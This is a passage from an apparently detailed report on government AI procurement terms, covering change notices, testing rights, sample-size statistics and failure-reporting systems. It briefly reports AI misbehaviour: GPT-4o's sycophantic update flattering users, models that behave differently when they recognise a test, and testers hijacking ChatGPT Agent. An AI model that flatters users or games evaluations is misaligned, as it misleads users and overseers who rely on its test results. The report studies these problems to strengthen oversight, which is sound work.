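All three versions of the clause include the 30-day and 15-day periods. The law firm PilieroMazza described the June terms on successor access as "far less burdensome" than the earlier version, but the March draft had the same periods and already required only reasonable efforts. Under that standard, a supplier that tries and fails to arrange the access has still complied, which may be why industry's objections led to many changes elsewhere in the clause between March and October but almost none here.

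To test a replacement before the old model stops, an agency needs early access to the new model as well as early notice of the change. Zava stresses this distinction in advising private buyers to copy the GSA terms. Suppose the supplier announces on 1 June that the old model will stop on 30 June, but gives the agency access to the new one only on 20 June. The agency then has 29 days' notice but ten days for testing. Zava suggests asking when the evaluation period starts and which endpoint (the address through which software reaches a model) the buyer's team can use while the old model is still running. The testing tools also have to last as long as the models. OpenAI scheduled the shutdown of Evals, its service for testing models, for 30 November 2026, the same day that one of Anthropic's models was due to retire. A team that relied on Evals to compare that model with its replacement would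 have had to rebuild its tests during the overlap.

Thirty calendar days contain about 21 working days, enough for the agency to connect the new model, run the letters through it, read the disagreements, send the supplier a list of faults, and test again after a repair. Fifteen calendar days contain about 11 working days, enough for one round of testing but probably not for a repair and a second round. The number of letters the agency would need is a separate problem.

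A lot therefore depends on the words "major" and "minor", which the March draft did not define. Companies choose version numbers partly for marketing, and a model whose version number barely changes can behave very differently from its predecessor. The buyer could define a major version as any release that changes the model's trained parameters. This would include a model retrained under its old name, which a supplier might otherwise not treat as a successor.

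The overlap duty also covers only models. If the supplier rewrites the assistant's instructions or tightens a filter, paragraph (i) gives the agency no time to compare the old and new versions. An agency could ask for this too. It would be the easiest comparison to provide, since the supplier would only need to keep two versions of a text file and run both with the same model.

Overlaps between models cost more. With a major version every month, the agency would spend 360 days a year (12 × 30) in evaluation periods, and the supplier would have to run two models for nearly the whole year. Monthly minor versions would take up 180 days. The agency could take only every third release, which would cut the total for major versions to 120 days, but it would wait up to three months for improvements. Security repairs can't wait even 15 days. A contract can let the supplier install an urgent repair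 at once if it sends the notice the same day and keeps the previous release ready to restore.

### Saying no

The agency has the right to evaluate a successor model, but not to reject it. Once the period ends, the supplier can switch off the old model even if the agency's tests went badly. The agency can suspend its use of the new one, but its staff would then have to sort letters by hand.

An agency that sets performance standards for new versions, as OMB's memo M-25-22 encourages, could also reserve the right to refuse a version that fails an agreed test. The supplier would then keep the old version running for up to 90 days while it fixes the fault. A time limit is necessary because someone has to pay for the computers that run the old model, and because old software accumulates security problems. The supplier may be unable to keep its promise if an upstream developer withdraws the model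 before the 90 days are over.

The March draft let the agency and the supplier revise the change-management paragraph for an individual order if both agreed. An agency with a large budget could have negotiated a longer overlap or a right of refusal. A small office with a deadline and only one willing supplier might have accepted weaker terms than the standard ones.

### Two faults from 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had combined several changes to the model's training, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone. The standard tests went well, and a small group of users who tried the new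 version liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. It reached all users on 25 April. OpenAI recognised the problem over the weekend and began restoring the old version on Monday 28 April.

A benefits agency might have built an advice service for claimants on this version, and the service might have agreed with a claimant who insisted that the appeal deadline couldn't apply to her. The seven-day notice would have helped the agency little. If OpenAI identified the fault on Sunday 27 April, the notice was due by 4 May, several days after the old version had returned and OpenAI had publicly explained itself. The agency could at least have used the dates to find the claimants who received bad advice.

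The 30-day notice in the June draft would have come early enough only if OpenAI had judged the update material beforehand, but the company expected the update to be fairly subtle and so did not announce it. The useful information was the testers' unease, and a contract could require the supplier to pass on its own reviewers' unresolved doubts before a release. Suppliers would dislike this and might respond by recording fewer doubts. An agency using a dated version of GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface would have avoided the episode, since the update did not alter those versions.

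A few months later, Anthropic received weeks of complaints about its Claude models. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company traced them to three separate bugs in the systems that run the models. No new model was involved. The first bug appeared on 5 August and at first sent about 0.8 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the problem much worse, and at its peak, in one hour on 31 August, 16 per cent of the model's requests went to the wrong servers. The other two bugs appeared around 25 and 26 August and disrupted how models chose their next word, so Thai or Chinese characters occasionally turned up in English answers.

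Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline, partly because the models often recover from isolated mistakes. The bugs also produced different symptoms on different types of server, and Anthropic's privacy rules limited its engineers' access to the conversations in which users had encountered them. Early complaints looked like ordinary variation. Anthropic began deploying a fix for the first bug on 4 September and published its account on 17 September.

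No reasonable list of reportable events would include a routine adjustment of server traffic, so only a duty based on effects could have covered this case. Even then, a supplier might have argued that a fault in 0.8 per cent of requests was not material, or that a bug is not a "change" with a "purpose" to describe. If the duty applied and Anthropic identified the first bug on the day it began the repair, Anthropic's own notice was due by 11 September. A prime contractor that first learned of the bug from the published account would have had until 24 September, 50 days after the first misdirected request.

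A notice that late could not have prevented any harm, but it would have been more useful than one about GPT-4o, because the decline was intermittent and an agency might never have noticed it. Staff could have rechecked the letters sorted between 5 August and the repair. Without a list of the affected requests, they would have had to reread 125 letters on average to find each one that had gone to the wrong server, since only 0.8 per cent had. The overlap duty would have given the agency nothing to compare, because the model itself had not changed.

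### Notice by risk, permission and plans agreed in advance

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving the security of cloud services, grades changes by risk. Under its 2025 standard, *Significant Change Notifications*, providers send no special notice of routine recurring changes such as ordinary patches. An "adaptive" change takes some planning but brings no serious new security risk, and providers report it within ten business days after finishing it. For a "transformative" change, which could alter the government's earlier judgement of the risk, they announce initial plans at least 30 business days ahead and final plans at least ten. They should also let agencies opt out where feasible.

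Grading spares officials from reading about every patch and reserves the long waits for major changes. However, the provider chooses the grade, and the grades measure security risk, so a model that misfiles appeals but leaks no data would hardly count as risky. Under the standard, a provider makes an adaptive change when it adds a model to an AI service that FedRAMP has already approved, if this exposes no federal data to a new service. An agency could then hear about the new model two weeks after it arrives. The long notice period also has a problem. It lasts thirty business days, or six weeks, so a provider making a transformative change every month would have to announce each one before finishing the last. FedRAMP's grades would suit the letter-sorting assistant better if the agency redefined them by the effect on claimants and required the long notice for anything that could alter how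 the assistant sorts appeals.

Australia's model AI clauses rely more on permission. The Digital Transformation Agency, which oversees the government's digital purchasing, publishes them as optional text for buyers to adapt. They deal separately with AI that a seller uses to provide a service and AI that the government buys as a product. In the first case, the seller must tell the buyer and get its agreement before using AI, so the buyer can refuse when it is easiest to do so.

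If a buyer extended this approach to every release, monthly updates would require 12 decisions a year for each product, or 360 for an agency with 30 AI products. Some requests would go unanswered, so the contract would need a rule for silence. If silence counts as consent, the buyer's right becomes only a notice period, and if it counts as refusal, an official's absence can delay a needed repair. Permission works best for rare decisions, such as whether a supplier may use AI at all or move to a different developer's model.

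The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a medical device in advance. A manufacturer ordinarily needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which would be slow for software that improves by retraining. Since 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, first finalised in December 2024, recommends that the plan describe the intended modifications, include a protocol for developing, testing and installing them, and assess their benefits and risks. If the manufacturer follows the protocol, it can make the planned changes without another submission.

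A benefits agency could write a similar plan into its contract. The supplier may retrain the assistant every month on newly labelled letters. Before each release, the supplier tests the new version on a fixed set of letters that it has not used for training. The new version must correctly sort at least 96 per cent of all letters and 90 per cent of handwritten appeals. If it passes, the supplier installs it and sends the agency the results the same day; otherwise the old version stays. Agency staff choose the test letters and set the limits at the start of the contract, so the monthly releases need little of their time.

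This design seems the best of the three for frequent, similar updates, but it requires a lot of work from the agency at the outset, and if the plan relied on poor test letters, bad releases would pass month after month. A benefits office also has only its contract to rely on, whereas the FDA can stop a manufacturer from selling a device. The FDA advises manufacturers to keep planned modifications few and specific enough to test. A supplier can describe next month's retraining that specifically, but not a successor model that an upstream developer hasn't built yet. When that model arrives, the agency will need the usual 30 days with both versions running.

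## Government testing of each release

Thirty days of access to a new model help an agency only if it can run its own cases through the model and act on the results. The supplier's test report is a poor substitute, because the supplier had no particular reason to test handwritten appeals. If the benefits agency keeps 200 handwritten appeals with known correct answers, it can find the fault in an afternoon, even if the supplier never thought to check for it and the upstream developer won't disclose anything about its training data.

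A right to test also makes the duty to give notice easier to enforce. An agency that runs the same letters every month will often see its results shift after a change that nobody reported. It can also look for faults that the developer did not think to measure. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, but an agency with an advice service for claimants could have kept 50 practice conversations in which a claimant insists that the appeal deadline doesn't apply to her. The first run would probably have shown the new version agreeing with her.

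Documents are still useful, because a test can reveal that the assistant misfiles appeals without revealing why.

### What a usable right to test includes

The agency has to test the assistant its staff will use. A supplier may instead offer access to the underlying model at a separate address, where it runs without the supplier's instructions and filters or the connection to the agency's records. The model may well sort letters differently there. Zava gives private buyers the same warning and suggests trying the testing route during the pilot, before the main contract begins. A successor model isn't yet part of the assistant, so the supplier should set up a copy of the whole assistant with the new model inside.

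The copy being tested has to stay the same until the test ends. If the supplier adjusts a filter on the sixth day of a ten-day test, the results cover two releases, and the agency has tested neither properly. The contract can require the supplier to freeze the settings and record the release identifier with every answer.

Even an unchanged system can sort the same letter differently each time, because language models usually generate text partly at random. The agency can measure this variation by running the old release twice on the same letters. If the two runs differ on eight letters in 1,000, a similar number of differences between the old release and the new one may be due to chance.

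The cases should come from the agency's own post, and experienced caseworkers should agree on the right answer to each. Mistakes in those answers can make the assistant look worse than it is. Suppose the agency wants to show that the assistant fails on fewer than one letter in 1,000, but the caseworkers have mislabelled one letter in 100. A perfect assistant would then appear to fail on ten letters in every 1,000.

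Finally, the agency needs permission to use its test results. Some software licences forbid customers to publish performance tests without the supplier's consent. Lawyers call these terms DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a database researcher whose unflattering measurements of Oracle's product in the early 1980s led the company to adopt one. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that the GSA clause overrides conflicting terms of service and click-through agreements, which gives agencies some protection. An agency would still benefit from stating in its order that it may share test results with auditors and other agencies, and may rely on those results when it refuses a release.

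### Paragraph (j) of the GSA clause

Paragraph (j) of the final text, Will reports, lets the government run automated tests on the language model. These can check whether the model is safe, truthful and unbiased, whether it produces "unsolicited ideological content", and anything else the government chooses to measure. The benefits agency would depend on that last category to test for misfiled appeals, which are not obviously a matter of bias, truthfulness or safety.

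According to Zava, the government can run its own automated benchmarks (fixed sets of test cases with a scoring method) on the system as deployed and configured for its users. The supplier must make best efforts to provide the tools and interfaces for this. GSA's first draft, in March, was firmer and said the contractor "must provide" them. If the supplier tries and fails to build an interface, the agency keeps its right to test but has to enter letters by hand. At two minutes each, 1,000 letters would take 33 hours. An agency can avoid this by making a working test interface a deliverable, due before the first release goes into use.

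The drafts also let the government keep its tests secret. Under the March text, benchmarks and test data counted as government data, and the government had no duty to disclose them. It could choose to share the results with the supplier to help with repairs. The June draft let the government test at any time without warning, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). The government had to reveal its methods only if it cited biased AI as the reason for acting against the supplier.

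Keeping test cases secret stops a supplier from preparing for the exact questions, but also from pointing out when the agency has marked a correct answer wrong. A reasonable compromise would be for the agency to keep most cases secret, give the supplier the scoring rules and a sample of the cases its system failed, and then replace the cases it disclosed.

What the tests would cover caused more argument than the testing procedure. The June draft required a model to be truthful and to act as a "neutral, nonpartisan tool". In its *GSA AI Terms and Conditions Comments* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (CGP) objected to both requirements. It argued that no available language model can guarantee true answers, and that officials would apply a word like "neutral" inconsistently without testable criteria. It also pointed out that a company that had configured everything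 correctly could still be liable for the behaviour of another company's base model. CGP asked GSA to use objective criteria or refer to an established evaluation framework.

GSA dropped the demand for neutrality and now asks for "reasonable efforts" to make a model prioritise accuracy and admit uncertainty. This is fairer to suppliers, but it makes a failed test weaker evidence of a breach. Under the June wording, a false answer was arguably a breach by itself. Now the agency might find 50 false answers and still have to show that the supplier hadn't tried hard enough to prevent them.

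The government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content." Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she did not know exactly what the phrase meant. She worried that officials could use it to reject companies whose models produced content the officials disliked. An agency can reduce that risk by writing down what counts before it runs the test. For a benefits assistant, the rule might be that an answer fails if it offers an opinion on welfare policy when the claimant asked only about a deadline. Officials with different politics could apply that rule and get nearly the same count.

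An agency that dislikes its test results can stop using the model. The June draft allowed suspension until the supplier had satisfactorily addressed performance issues, whereas the final text allows it "at any time". The agency can therefore protect claimants without first convincing the supplier that its statistics are right.

The right covers only automated assessments, which leaves out some valuable tests. Caseworkers who use a new release for a morning may notice that its explanations have become harder to check, and security specialists may find ways to trick it that a fixed set of questions would miss. The agency should ask for these tests separately. It also has to decide how many cases to run, what score counts as a pass, whether the supplier must freeze the system, and who pays for the computing, none of which GSA's March draft addressed.

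### Why testers have to work from samples

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives more guidance on how to test. It is for government teams that do developmental testing, which finds faults and measures performance while engineers can still change the design. It starts from the premise that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components.

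If an ordinary program handles every payment under £1,000 with the same few lines of code, a tester can try a handful of amounts and be fairly confident about the rest. A machine-learning model has no such lines to read. The guidebook lists as difficulties unpredictable outputs, sensitivity to small changes in the input, opacity, very large numbers of parameters and a complicated dependence on training data. A model might therefore sort a clean letter correctly but misfile the same letter with a coffee stain on it. Rapid configuration changes also make testing harder.

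The Department of Defense brings testers in early and keeps them involved. They check whether each requirement is testable before the contractor starts building, and their results inform decisions about how troops will use the system. The guidebook describes testing as a continuous process throughout development and use, instead of a series of separate events. It recommends supplementing physical trials with formal methods.

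A government team can work this way only if the contract gives it access to unfinished versions. A supplier that has promised a single acceptance test could reasonably refuse to hand over a prototype, or charge for it. The guidebook is advice to testers, so its recommendations bind a supplier only if the contract includes them.

The 2025 edition concentrates on machine learning in general and leaves the particular problems of testing generative AI to later editions. The GSA clause covers large language models, a form of generative AI, but it is a contract term and does not explain how to test them. A civilian agency with a new chatbot therefore has a clear right to test it but would have to adapt methods that the military wrote largely for other systems.

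### How many cases are enough

Suppose the supplier has improved the letter-sorting assistant, and the agency wants evidence that it now loses fewer than one appeal in 1,000. Staff run *n* appeals through it and find no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the probability of a clean run is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The agency can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any failure rate that would make a clean run less than 5 per cent likely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of approximately

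*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean cases, the agency can say only that the failure rate is probably below 1 per cent. To say that it is probably below one in 1,000, the agency needs about 3,000 clean cases. If one case fails, it needs about 4,740 cases in total, and if two fail, about 6,300. After 40 clean handwritten appeals, the failure rate for such appeals could still be as high as about 7 per cent.

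The cases must also be independent, and letters often aren't. If the 3,000 appeals came from 300 claimants who wrote ten each, an assistant that can't read one person's handwriting might fail on all ten. Let *m* be the number of letters per claimant and *ρ* the correlation between results for the same claimant, from 0 (no connection) to 1 (all ten succeed or fail together). The effective number of cases is

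*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*].

With a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 letters provide about as much information as 545 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from one in 1,000 to about one in 180. The agency would learn more from one letter from each of 1,000 people.

Detecting a decline between releases is a separate calculation. Suppose the old release fails on 2 per cent of letters and the agency wants to notice if the new one fails on 4 per cent. It must accept some risk of error in both directions. A common choice is a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and an 80 per cent chance, known as the power of the test, of detecting a real rise of this size. If each release sorts a different set of letters, the number needed per release is

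*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen error risks. With rates of 0.02 and 0.04, the answer is about 1,140.

A computer could sort that many letters in minutes, but establishing the right answers takes longer. If the agency insists on letters that arrive during a 15-day evaluation period, caseworkers must check 76 a day for each release, or 152 a day in total. At four minutes a letter, that is about ten hours of staff time every day, including weekends. An agency that has already labelled a set of old letters can avoid most of this work, which is a good reason to build the set before any replacement is due.

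Detecting smaller declines takes far more letters. To notice a rise from 2 to 3 per cent, the agency would need about 3,820 per release, because detecting a change half as large takes roughly four times as many letters. But about 200 handwritten appeals per release are enough to detect a large decline, such as a doubling of their failure rate from 10 to 20 per cent.

Those 200 could still be hard to collect. Only 40 of the 2,000 letters in the agency's original test were handwritten appeals, so a random sample would need about 10,000 letters to include 200 of them. The agency should select them deliberately and report their score separately, because including so many of them in the overall score would understate the assistant's performance on ordinary post.

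### Comparing two releases on the same cases

The agency can learn more from its labelled letters by testing both releases on the same ones. Suppose it runs 1,000 letters through both releases, and the old one fails on 20 and the new one on 30.

| | New release correct | New release wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old release correct | 955 | 25 | 980 |
| Old release wrong | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 970 | 30 | 1,000 |

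The new release fixes 15 old errors and introduces 25 regressions. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only these 40 letters, because letters that both releases got right or wrong reveal nothing about which is better. If the new release were no worse overall, regressions and fixes should be about equally common. The test statistic is

(25 − 15)² / (25 + 15) = 2.5.

The *p*-value is about 0.11, so a gap at least this large would occur in roughly one comparison in nine even if the two releases had the same failure rate. The change is not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, which would have required 27 regressions and 13 fixes among 40 such letters.

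The data don't support a claim by the supplier that the new release is as good as the old one. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in the failure rate runs from a fall of about 0.2 percentage points to a rise of about 2.2, so the true rate might have more than doubled. A contract that lets a supplier install any release that is "not significantly worse" would reward small tests, since almost no difference is statistically significant in a sample of 100 letters. A better contract would require evidence that the release is *not* worse by more than an agreed margin. If the margin were one percentage point, this release would fail, because the interval extends well beyond it.

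The 25 regressions also matter regardless of how many fixes there are. A caseworker can read all 40 letters in less than three hours. Suppose she finds that 14 of the regressions but only one of the fixes are handwritten appeals, and that most of the other fixes are changes of address. The agency would have good reason to refuse the release, since a misdirected change of address does little harm and a lost appeal letter may cost a claimant months of income.

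The handwritten appeals alone give a McNemar statistic of 11.3 and a *p*-value below 0.001. If the agency found the pattern by searching, it should be a little careful with that figure, because dividing 40 letters by handwriting, length, language, region and form number is likely to produce some group that looks bad by chance. The agency can avoid this problem by naming the important groups before the test or by repeating the comparison on new handwritten appeals. Staff should also run the 25 letters several times, since the model's answers to a few of them may vary from run to run.

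Testing both releases on the same letters also reduces labelling. If the releases continue to disagree about as often as they did here, the agency could detect a rise from 2 to 3 per cent with about 3,140 letters, instead of the 7,640 it would need in total with separate sets.

### Shared test sites and suppliers who prepare for them

Building test sets is expensive, and many offices want to test the same models. The British Ministry of Defence launched a shared facility, the AI Model Arena, in November 2025 to compare suppliers' models on defence tasks. A shared facility lets a small buying team use tests it couldn't have built, and every supplier is tested under the same conditions. It is most useful when the ministry is choosing which product to buy. After the purchase, the chosen supplier would have to bring back each major release for testing.

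Suppliers can also tune a model to do well on a shared test. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena, a public site with a similar name but no connection to the ministry, where users vote for the better of two answers. That version, which Meta had tuned for conversation, ranked second. Meta released a different version for download, and it ranked around thirtieth when the site later tested it. A buyer who relied on the first ranking would have chosen a model it couldn't obtain.

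Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported later that month that Meta had privately tried 27 versions on the site before the launch. Repeated entries can raise a score even if nobody cheats. On a test of 1,000 letters, an assistant with a true accuracy of 96 per cent will typically score within about 0.6 points of that. If a supplier submits 27 equally good versions whose errors are unrelated, and reports only the best result, that score will be about 1.2 points too high. In practice the versions would share many errors, so the gain would be smaller. A buyer can limit it by restricting the number of attempts and scoring the final version on cases that were not used to test earlier ones.

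An agency's private test set also becomes less useful with use, because each run on the production system sends the test letters through the computers of the supplier or the upstream developer. GSA's March draft prohibited the most direct misuse by barring suppliers from training models on government data, including these tests. An engineer could still learn from the logs what kinds of letter the agency tends to test. The agency could reserve a third of its cases for important decisions and replace some of the others every few months.

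### What a clean result can miss

Old letters can't represent everything that will arrive next year. If the government introduces a new disability benefit in April, the agency's test set will contain no letters about it, and a perfect score won't show how the assistant handles them. Staff can add cases when a form or rule changes, or when the assistant fails in use. They can also compare the test set with a random sample of each month's post to check that handwriting, languages and topics still appear in similar proportions.

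Testing the assistant's answers also doesn't show how caseworkers use them. Suppose the old release misfiles 20 appeals in 1,000 and caseworkers catch 15, leaving five errors that affect claimants. The new release misfiles only 12, but its explanations are so confident that caseworkers check less carefully and catch just four, leaving eight. The automated test would still show an improvement. To detect the harm, the agency would have to watch caseworkers use both releases, with some known errors mixed into their work.

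Some models can recognise signs of a test and behave differently during it, so good results may overstate how well these models behave in ordinary use.

### Testing agreements with AI developers

Two governments also test models they may not have bought. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for joint research and for access to their major new models before and after public release. It planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

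CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and said it had renegotiated the earlier ones to fit the Trump administration's AI policy. The agreements now centre on national security. CAISI tests models before release for dangerous capabilities in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons development. Developers often supply versions with fewer safeguards than the public will get, so that testers can also measure capabilities that the safeguards would usually block.

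The British AI Security Institute, which opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, does similar work. It depends on developers' cooperation and has no power to demand a model. In 2025 the British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, which are not legally binding and cover research into security risks and possible uses of AI in public services.

Developers can fix flaws quickly when they cooperate closely with government testers. In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could operate a web browser and other software for its user, and found two previously unknown security flaws. By combining them with a technique for hijacking the agent, the testers could take control of the session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. A benefits agency running 1,000 letters through an assistant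 would not have found these flaws. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

However, the institutes' tests can't replace the agency's own. A model may pass every check on whether it helps with biological weapons and still be unable to read an elderly claimant's handwriting. The institutes also generally receive a model before a prime contractor adds instructions, filters and data sources.

A purchase contract also gives the agency rights that it can enforce against the company it pays, and the agency can stop using the product if the results are bad. A developer that withdraws from a voluntary agreement loses goodwill and free expert testing but breaks no promise to deliver a working service. The institutes give their findings to the developer first. The public may get only a summary, and the institutes' agreements don't entitle a benefits agency to anything more.

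Their one great advantage is that they reach the upstream developer directly, whereas a prime contractor that rents a model may have no right to examine it without its safeguards. The agency could therefore require the prime contractor to say whether either institute has evaluated the model, and to pass on any findings that the developer allows it to share. Before relying on any findings, staff should check that the institute tested the version of the model that the assistant uses.

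## Failure reports and the measurement of reliability

Even a well-tested release will misfile some letters once it is in use. Finding these failures does the agency little good unless somebody records them and the supplier has to act on them. Defence engineers have long done this with a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS), for which the US military issued a standard, MIL-STD-2155, in 1985.

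### From a failure to a checked repair

FRACAS is a closed loop, which means a failure report stays open until someone has shown that the repair works. For the letter-sorting assistant, the loop would have four steps.

1. A caseworker finds an appeal in the complaints queue and logs the failure. The entry gives the letter, the time, the correct queue and the identifier of the release that sorted it.
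2. The supplier's engineer looks for the cause. She finds that the assistant shrinks large scans before reading them, which blurs handwriting.
3. The supplier fixes the fault by leaving handwritten pages at full size.
4. The supplier and the agency check the fix on the original letter, on other handwritten appeals and on ordinary letters, in case it has caused new errors. If it passes, they close the report.

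The engineer can miss a real fault because a language model may sort the same letter differently each time. If the assistant misfiles a letter three times in ten, a single rerun has a 70 per cent chance of filing it correctly, and she might close the report as "could not reproduce". With ten reruns, the chance that all of them look normal falls to about 3 per cent. She may find only the condition that triggers the failure, such as faint pencil, and never learn what goes wrong inside the model, but that is enough to write a new test and warn caseworkers.

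On many defence programmes, a failure review board decides when to close each report. A monthly call could be enough for a benefits agency, provided the supplier can't close a report alone.

The GSA clause and its drafts cover parts of this loop, and an agency would have to write the rest into its order.

| Step | What the GSA texts ask of the supplier | What the agency should add |
|---|---|---|
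| Log the failure | March draft: a channel for reporting operational concerns. Final text: notice of material declines in performance | A shared log of every failure, including those the supplier finds itself |
| Find the cause | Final text: summaries of what an agentic system did, under paragraph (f) | A written analysis within, say, 20 working days |
| Fix it | June draft: a description of repair or rollback options after an emergency change | Deadlines for a repair or a workaround, set by severity |
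| Check the fix | Final text: best efforts to support the government's automated tests | A retest by the supplier, and the agency's agreement before the report closes |

The channel in GSA's March draft would have let staff report a concern "without requiring incident classification". This is sensible, since a caseworker with one misfiled letter shouldn't have to decide whether it is a security matter. But the draft didn't require the supplier to answer these reports. It was stricter about security incidents, for which the supplier had to describe the scope, the data affected, the immediate remedy, the timetable for resolution and the measures to prevent a recurrence, though not the cause.

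### What counts as a failure

Suppose the assistant puts 30 letters in the wrong queue in one week. Caseworkers move 24 of them to the right queue in time. Five claimants lose money or miss a deadline, and one letter containing medical details goes to an outside firm that has no right to see it.

A failure is any output or action that falls short of what the contract requires, whether or not it hurts anyone, so the week had 30 failures. The 24 that caseworkers caught were also near misses, meaning failures stopped before they caused harm. The letter that went to the outside firm was also a security incident. The agency gets 30 reports if the contract requires a report of every failure, six if it requires reports only of harm, and one if it requires reports only of security incidents.

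The March draft's reporting duty used the narrowest of these definitions, taken from the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014. That law defines an incident as an event that, without lawful authority, endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, or one that violates or threatens to violate the law or security policies. A misfiled appeal fits this definition poorly, because nobody broke in and the agency had authorised the assistant to sort the letter. A lawyer might argue that misfiling the appeal violated the claimant's legal rights, but the supplier's security team would probably never log it as an incident.

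Near misses are worth reporting because they are more common than harmful failures and often have the same causes. They also show how much the agency depends on its caseworkers to catch errors. If two experienced caseworkers leave and their replacements catch only 12 of the misfiled letters, the number of harmful failures rises from six to 18, even though the assistant hasn't changed.

Suppliers will dispute some reports. US defence programmes hold scoring conferences at which officials decide which failures to charge to the contractor and which to attribute to other causes, such as operator error. An AI supplier could argue that handwritten appeals fell outside the intended use, or that a letter was both a complaint and an appeal and so had no single right answer. The agency should keep one count of all failures for the engineers and another of chargeable failures for deciding payment. If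 it kept only one count, a failure ruled not chargeable would also disappear from the engineering record.

### Measuring whether a system is improving

Reliability growth is the fall in a system's failure rate as people find, report and fix its faults. In the 1960s James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, noticed that the cumulative failure rates of several machines fell along a straight line when he plotted them against operating time on logarithmic scales. Larry Crow, a statistician at the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA), turned the pattern into a statistical model in the 1970s.

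In the Crow-AMSAA model, the expected number of failures by time *t* is

*N*(*t*) = λ*t*ᵝ.

The parameter λ (lambda) sets the scale and equals the expected number of failures in the first hour. The parameter β (beta) describes the trend. The failure rate at time *t* is the slope of this curve:

λβ*t*ᵝ⁻¹.

If β is below 1, the failure rate falls over time and the system is improving. If β equals 1, the rate is constant, and if β is above 1, the system is getting worse.

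If λ = 0.4, β = 0.7 and *t* = 1,000 hours, the expected number of failures is 0.4 × 1,000^(0.7), which is about 0.4 × 126, or 50. The current failure rate is 0.4 × 0.7 × 1,000^(−0.3), which is about 0.035 failures per hour. Dividing one by this rate gives the current mean time between failures, about 28 hours.

Dividing 1,000 hours by 50 failures gives an average of only 20 hours between failures, because it includes the early period when failures were more frequent. The agency wants the current figure because its staff are using the system as it is now. The model also gives a rough idea of how slowly the system improves.

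| Operating time | Expected failures so far | Current mean time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 10 | 14 hours |
| 1,000 hours | 50 | 28 hours |
| 10,000 hours | 252 | 57 hours |

When β is 0.7, the system's total running time has to grow about tenfold for the time between failures to double. A supplier that promises to double reliability next quarter is therefore promising to fix faults much faster than it has so far, or to deliver a different system.

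To estimate β, an analyst needs the time of every failure. If *n* failures occur at times *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on during a total of *T* hours, the usual estimate is

β = *n* / Σ ln(*T* / *t*ᵢ).

Early failures make the logarithms larger and so lower β. A monthly total isn't enough for this formula, so the contract should require the supplier to report the date and time of each failure.

The number of failures determines how far the agency can trust the estimate of β. With 50 failures and an estimate of 0.7, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.91, which is good evidence of improvement. With 10 failures and the same estimate, it runs from about 0.34 to 1.20, so the system might be getting worse.

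Hours also measure use better for aircraft engines than for office software. The assistant may sit idle overnight and receive twice as many letters in January as in June. If the supplier reports how many letters each release has sorted, the agency can let *t* stand for the number of letters instead of hours.

### When failures go unreported

In the worked example, suppose caseworkers consistently report half of all failures. The log then contains 25 failures instead of 50, and 25 is the number the model would predict with λ at 0.2. The estimate of β stays at 0.7, so the agency sees the right trend. But the apparent time between failures doubles from about 28 hours to about 57. In general, if people report a constant fraction *q* of failures, the apparent time between failures is the true time divided by *q*.

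A decline in reporting does more damage. Caseworkers may report diligently at first, then start correcting errors without reporting them because nobody answers. The supplier may also report less if each admitted failure costs it money. Suppose the assistant keeps failing 20 times in every 250 hours, while the share of failures that people report falls from 90 to 30 per cent.

| Period | Actual failures | Share reported | Failures in the log |
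|---|---|---|---|
| Hours 0–250 | 20 | 90% | 18 |
| Hours 250–500 | 20 | 70% | 14 |
| Hours 500–750 | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Hours 750–1,000 | 20 | 30% | 6 |

Fitting the Crow-AMSAA model to the last column gives a β of about 0.67 and a current mean time between failures of about 31 hours. The true β is 1, since nobody has fixed anything and the assistant has failed every 12.5 hours throughout. The fitted β still implies slightly faster reliability growth than in the worked example.

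A stable system can also seem to be failing more often, for example if the agency trains its staff to recognise errors and the number of reports doubles. A manager who treats every rise in reports as bad news will discourage staff from reporting.

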